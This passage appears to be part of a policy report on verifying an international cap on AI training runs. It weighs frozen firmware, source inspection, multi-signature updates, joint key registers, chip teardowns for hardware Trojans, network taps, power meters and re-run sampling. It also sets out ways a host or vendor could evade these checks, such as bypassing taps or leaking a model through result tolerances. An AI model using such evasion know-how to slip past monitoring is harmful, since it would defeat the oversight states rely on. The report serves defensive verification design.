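One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. NVIDIA's legal sales there would then remain at Hopper's level or below, and Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation on Hopper. To check compliance with an agreement in Chinese data centres using Fleet Intelligence, the US government would have to rely on unattested data for those chips or persuade NVIDIA to add attestation for them.

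## What would have to change before a distrustful state could accept the reports?

A rival state could demand changes that limit what NVIDIA can do alone, or it could collect evidence with equipment other than the GPU. Such changes would help only if NVIDIA also wrote firmware that records a chip's work. Suppose NVIDIA has done so, and the United States and China want to use the records to enforce a cap on training runs.

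### Freezing one firmware version

The simplest change is to write the hashes of one firmware version into the agreement and count any other hash as a breach. Verifiers could enforce this on chips already sold, using saved reference files and NVIDIA's local verifier. This would stop NVIDIA from passing off altered firmware as a routine update. But the approved version might already contain a hidden function, and NVIDIA could still certify a fake GPU or use a copied key.

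AI companies would resist a long freeze, because they would also have to keep the matching driver and forgo its later fixes and features. Each new generation of chips would need its own approved version. A waiting period might be easier to accept. NVIDIA could submit each update to both states, say, 90 days before hosts installed it. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, which a cheating state might try to exploit.

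### Reading and rebuilding the source code

NVIDIA could let engineers from both states read the firmware's source code in a guarded room. The engineers could then build the firmware themselves, as CENSUS did with one of Intel's programs, and compare its hash with the one in a chip's report to confirm that the chip runs that code. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same code and tools always produce an identical file. NVIDIA could add its signature afterwards, so the engineers wouldn't need its private key.

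NVIDIA could then no longer ship firmware that differs from its description. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states could also create the reference values together by emulating a correct start-up, so they would not have to get them from NVIDIA.

Inspectors could still miss a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. Baker and colleagues note that programmers have found over 1,000 security flaws in the Linux operating system in recent years, even though its code has been public for decades. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would give stronger assurance. It takes a lot of work and suits small programs best, so NVIDIA could help by putting the record-keeping code in a small, separate program.

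Inspectors might also have to open some chips and read the memory that holds the start-up code, because malicious firmware might report the hash of clean firmware.

NVIDIA would resist disclosing the code because it is a trade secret. The US government might also fear that Chinese engineers would find flaws in it and save them for attacks. Baker and colleagues reply that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips, so disclosure might be less damaging than it appears.

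### Requiring a second signature

At present, NVIDIA's signature alone is enough to make a GPU accept new firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a rule that would share this power. A device stores the public keys of $n$ parties and counts how many of them, $s$, have signed an update:

$$\text{Accept the update} \iff s \ge k$$

The agreement would set $k$, the number of signatures required. The rule was proposed for a separate monitoring processor, but a GPU could follow it too.

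| Signatures required | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA and China | Either can block an urgent fix |
| Any two of NVIDIA, China and a neutral state | NVIDIA and the neutral state can outvote China |
| China alone | American hosts must run whatever China signs |

If the verifier alone could sign firmware, the host would have to trust the verifier's firmware. This would be even less acceptable in case 2, where the United States would gain direct control over the firmware in Chinese data centres. Requiring both signatures is better, but it would not reveal a hidden function that both signers had missed, or stop NVIDIA from certifying a fake GPU. The US government would also dislike giving China a veto over security fixes for American chips.

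Existing chips check firmware only against NVIDIA's key. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer firmware approval to a verifier by revoking the vendor's key, but they do not show that an NVIDIA GPU allows this. NVIDIA could instead write a loader that refuses any main program without China's signature. But NVIDIA could later sign another loader without that check, and China would have to notice that the loader's hash had changed. On existing chips, a second signature would therefore add little to a freeze.

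### Joint registers of chips and firmware

NVIDIA alone also decides which keys belong to genuine GPUs. The two states could instead control the root certificate jointly, so that each new GPU's certificate would need both their signatures. In a looser arrangement, each state would keep its own register of keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party that monitors manufacturing could publish a table of device keys, so that outsiders can check that the tables agree. A verifier would accept a GPU only if its key appeared in every table.

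For chips already sold, inspectors could visit a data centre, connect directly to each GPU, send it a random number to sign (a nonce), and record its certificate in a register. NVIDIA could not add a fake GPU to the register later, and the states could agree that a revocation counts only if both accept it. But inspectors could not tell from the register whether NVIDIA had kept copies of the GPUs' private keys. Future chips could generate their keys internally, and inspectors could check that part of the design.

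A public firmware log would list the hash of every version that NVIDIA signs. Each new entry $e_i$ would change the fingerprint of the whole log:

$$L_i = h(L_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Here $L_i$ is the new fingerprint, $L_{i-1}$ is the previous one and $h$ is a hash function. If NVIDIA altered an old entry, every later fingerprint would change. China and a bank in Zurich could compare fingerprints to check whether NVIDIA had shown them the same list. If verifiers rejected all unlisted firmware, NVIDIA could not make a special version for one data centre without everyone seeing its hash.

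NVIDIA could still sign something and leave it out of the log. Petrie and Aarne think that to rule this out, a verifier would probably need evidence from every device that holds the signing key. The log would probably meet less opposition than the other remedies, because it reveals only hashes and would help ordinary customers. The joint root would be much harder to negotiate, since it would bring foreign inspectors into factories and give China a say in which American chips count as genuine.

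### Opening randomly chosen chips

None of these measures would expose a hidden circuit. To look for one, inspectors could take chips at random from working data centres and scan them layer by layer against NVIDIA's design files. If a fraction $f$ of the chips had been altered, a sample of $n$ chips would include at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If one chip in a hundred had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time. At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million, which large states could afford for a treaty.

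The alteration would be much harder to recognise, and NVIDIA might also have hidden something in the design. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, or by scanning only the security section, which would leave the rest of the chip unexamined.

Some hidden circuits may also go undetected under a microscope. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes Trojans that add no components and change only the chemical treatment of the silicon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

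NVIDIA would resist handing over its design files, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips, would probably object too. If inspectors found a Trojan, no firmware update could remove it. The table shows how much of each remedy would work without new chips.

| Remedy | Chips already sold | What new silicon could add |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Works now | The chip refuses every other version |
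| Source inspection | Works if NVIDIA opens the code | Start-up code that is easier to examine |
| Second signature | Only through firmware that NVIDIA can replace | A check that NVIDIA cannot remove |
| Joint key register | Works, but copied keys may exist | Keys that never leave the chip |
| Public firmware log | Works if verifiers enforce it | The chip refuses unlisted firmware |
| Teardown | Finds some Trojans but cannot repair them | A simpler security section to scan |

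### Evidence from outside the GPU

Some researchers would rather not depend on the GPU's reports at all. Baker and colleagues argue that separate devices avoid the worst security problems. With on-chip verification, the same chip runs the AI and checks it, so better security may mean a slower chip or a later release. A separate device can be simple and come from a supplier the verifier trusts, and technicians can attach it to chips already in use.

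In a draft, Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist their own governments. The proposed alternative depends on network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable.

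1. A tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and hashes it.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier through an optical fibre. A glass splitter sends the host the same signal, so the host can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The host keeps the original data.
4. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre.
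5. Computers from the host's state, the verifier's state and a third party each re-run the work that the data represent.
6. If they agree, only a short result leaves the room.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The host can't change its data later, because the new data wouldn't match the hash. The verifier's computers process the host's secrets but can't send them out, because the host can monitor every cable.

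A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, moves the checking much closer to the GPU. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a small "guarantee processor" monitors the data going to and from the AI chip, determines whether the work follows the rules and signs a certificate. A sealed enclosure reveals tampering. One version replaces the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster.

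Both states would have to trust the guarantee processor, a requirement Cankaya wants to avoid. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and checking randomly chosen processors against it. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority's answer. Checking this processor is more promising than inspecting a whole GPU, because it can be much smaller and its maker has fewer trade secrets to protect.

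Power meters are simpler. According to Petrie and Aarne, a B200 can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, so 10,000 busy chips would use about 12 megawatts, and a host could hardly claim they were idle. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

A verifier can re-run samples of the recorded work to show what the busy chips were doing. Suppose an American company with 100,000 GPUs disguised a run of $10^{26}$ operations as ordinary customer work spread over a year. About 7.9 per cent of its records would be false, and 100 random checks would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The verifier would still have to recognise it, and a host could prepare data that gave the expected answer without doing the claimed work. Baker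 and colleagues list tests against this, such as requiring a random order for the training data, but note that researchers have done few experiments on them.

The verifier also needs machines it trusts for the re-run. Scher and Thiergart say that a jointly trusted data centre would raise the same fears about hidden functions in chips from NVIDIA and its suppliers, and that open-source processors are much slower. Cankaya proposes running the heavy calculation on an untrusted GPU that has no access to the result the host claimed. A small trusted computer would then compare the two results. A compromised GPU would lack the information needed to forge a matching answer.

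### Problems with the outside devices

Taps can monitor the answering of customers' questions more easily than training. They can be placed around a group of a few hundred chips that answer questions, but a large training run may need them around the whole cluster. Otherwise, they would have to read the much faster links between servers or chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that the data from one such tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record only samples of the traffic.

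A host could also hide data in ordinary answers. The same AI calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, so a verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could use this tolerance to leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results every time would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some.

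NVIDIA's confidential mode can also hinder verification, because a tap on an encrypted link records data that the verifier can't read. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the host store the encryption keys and supply them when a verifier challenges a record. Alternatively, Blackwell GPUs could attest with confidential mode off, as they already do in Fleet Intelligence.

All these designs depend on guarding the building, because a host could get around the tap by running an extra cable past it, or by sending data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya therefore wants guards or cameras to record everyone who enters, and sensors to detect unusual signals. AI companies and military users would dislike this. A failed check might also come from a broken part or a cosmic ray rather than cheating, so the two states would need an agreed way to investigate before accusing anyone.

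Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their tap in software but have not built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working FlexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, and acknowledge that states could probably break into today's best sealed enclosures.

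### What replacement would cost

Development is cheap compared with replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $606 billion. The real figure could be quite different, because chip prices vary and some chips may not need replacing.

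Cankaya wants outside equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the 4 million H100s, those limits would be $12 billion and $1.2 billion. Nobody has yet built the system at a scale that would test these targets.

Another reason to keep the existing chips is the time needed to replace them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, including one to four years to change the leading designs. Delaying an agreement until then would leave several years of training unchecked.

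Baker and colleagues say today's on-chip mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough, and would use them as one of several layers alongside taps, sensors, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. States could also start with the methods outside the chip and replace the chips gradually.

### The case for on-chip evidence

A device outside the GPU has to infer what happens inside, so its measurements have larger errors. Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. The margin matters more as AI improves, because developers need less computing to reach the same ability. Missing 5 per cent of a developer's computing might be harmless at first but enough for a dangerous model a few years later.

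Petrie and Aarne call the GPU's small processors "especially promising" because these processors have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with. They add that inspectors may find it harder to confirm what firmware on a closed chip does than to check a dedicated processor. They would use confidential computing between states, supported by other sensors and intelligence, until engineers develop hardware that both sides can trust.

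Ansari similarly proposes using the counters already in GPUs for cooperative domestic regulation now, and enclosed guarantee processors for more demanding uses later. He also argues that treaty hardware only has to make tampering evident, the standard international nuclear inspectors use. This is easier than making tampering impossible, but it helps more against a host than against NVIDIA, which would not need to tamper with a chip it had designed to produce false reports.

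### One system in Texas and Shanghai

Suppose the two states combine a frozen firmware version and a joint register of GPU keys with taps, power meters and re-run samples, and install the same system in one data centre in Texas and one in Shanghai.

In Texas, where China is the verifier, the outside devices do most of the work. The power meters show how busy the GPUs are, and Chinese and third-party computers re-run samples of what the host says they were doing. NVIDIA's reports add three things:

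- They show which registered GPUs are present, so the host can't quietly swap some of them for unregistered ones.
- They can catch an American company that is cheating without its government's help.
- They force a cheating government to involve people at NVIDIA as well as at the data centre, and any of those people might talk.

In Shanghai, the United States is the verifier and can trust NVIDIA far more. It mainly worries that the Chinese host will attack the chips physically, as TEE.fail did with a CPU. The taps and meters would make such an attack less useful, because the false reports would also have to match the recorded traffic and power use.

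The taps also benefit the Chinese host, which can see every message that leaves the building, so the firmware would have difficulty leaking secrets through the monitored cables. If the United States forged a report of a violation, China could offer its own traffic records for re-running, and the American verifier would already hold the matching hashes. But the taps would not protect the host from a hidden off switch.

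Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much each layer contributes. Suppose each verifier starts with a 50 per cent suspicion of cheating, and the outside checks miss one cheat in five. In Texas, 30.7 per cent of cheats pass attestation, as in the earlier example where NVIDIA might help. In Shanghai, half pass because of physical attacks. These inputs are again illustrative. If the two layers fail independently, the chance of cheating after a clean result is as follows:

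| Evidence | Texas | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reports alone | 23% | 33% |
| Outside checks alone | 17% | 17% |
| Both | 6% | 9% |

In both places, the two layers together give the verifier more than 90 per cent confidence, which neither gives alone. But the Texas figure would return to 17 per cent if China were certain that NVIDIA would help the US government cheat, because the reports would then add nothing. In that case, China would gain more from better taps and more re-runs than from any improvement to attestation.

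The agreement would also have to cover conflicting evidence, such as when NVIDIA's report shows no problem but nobody can reproduce the traffic. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires hosts to power off chips whose use verifiers cannot check well enough, and requires inspectors to keep confirming that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. Every false alarm would hurt the host, so both states would probably want to limit how long a shutdown could last without proof of a violation.
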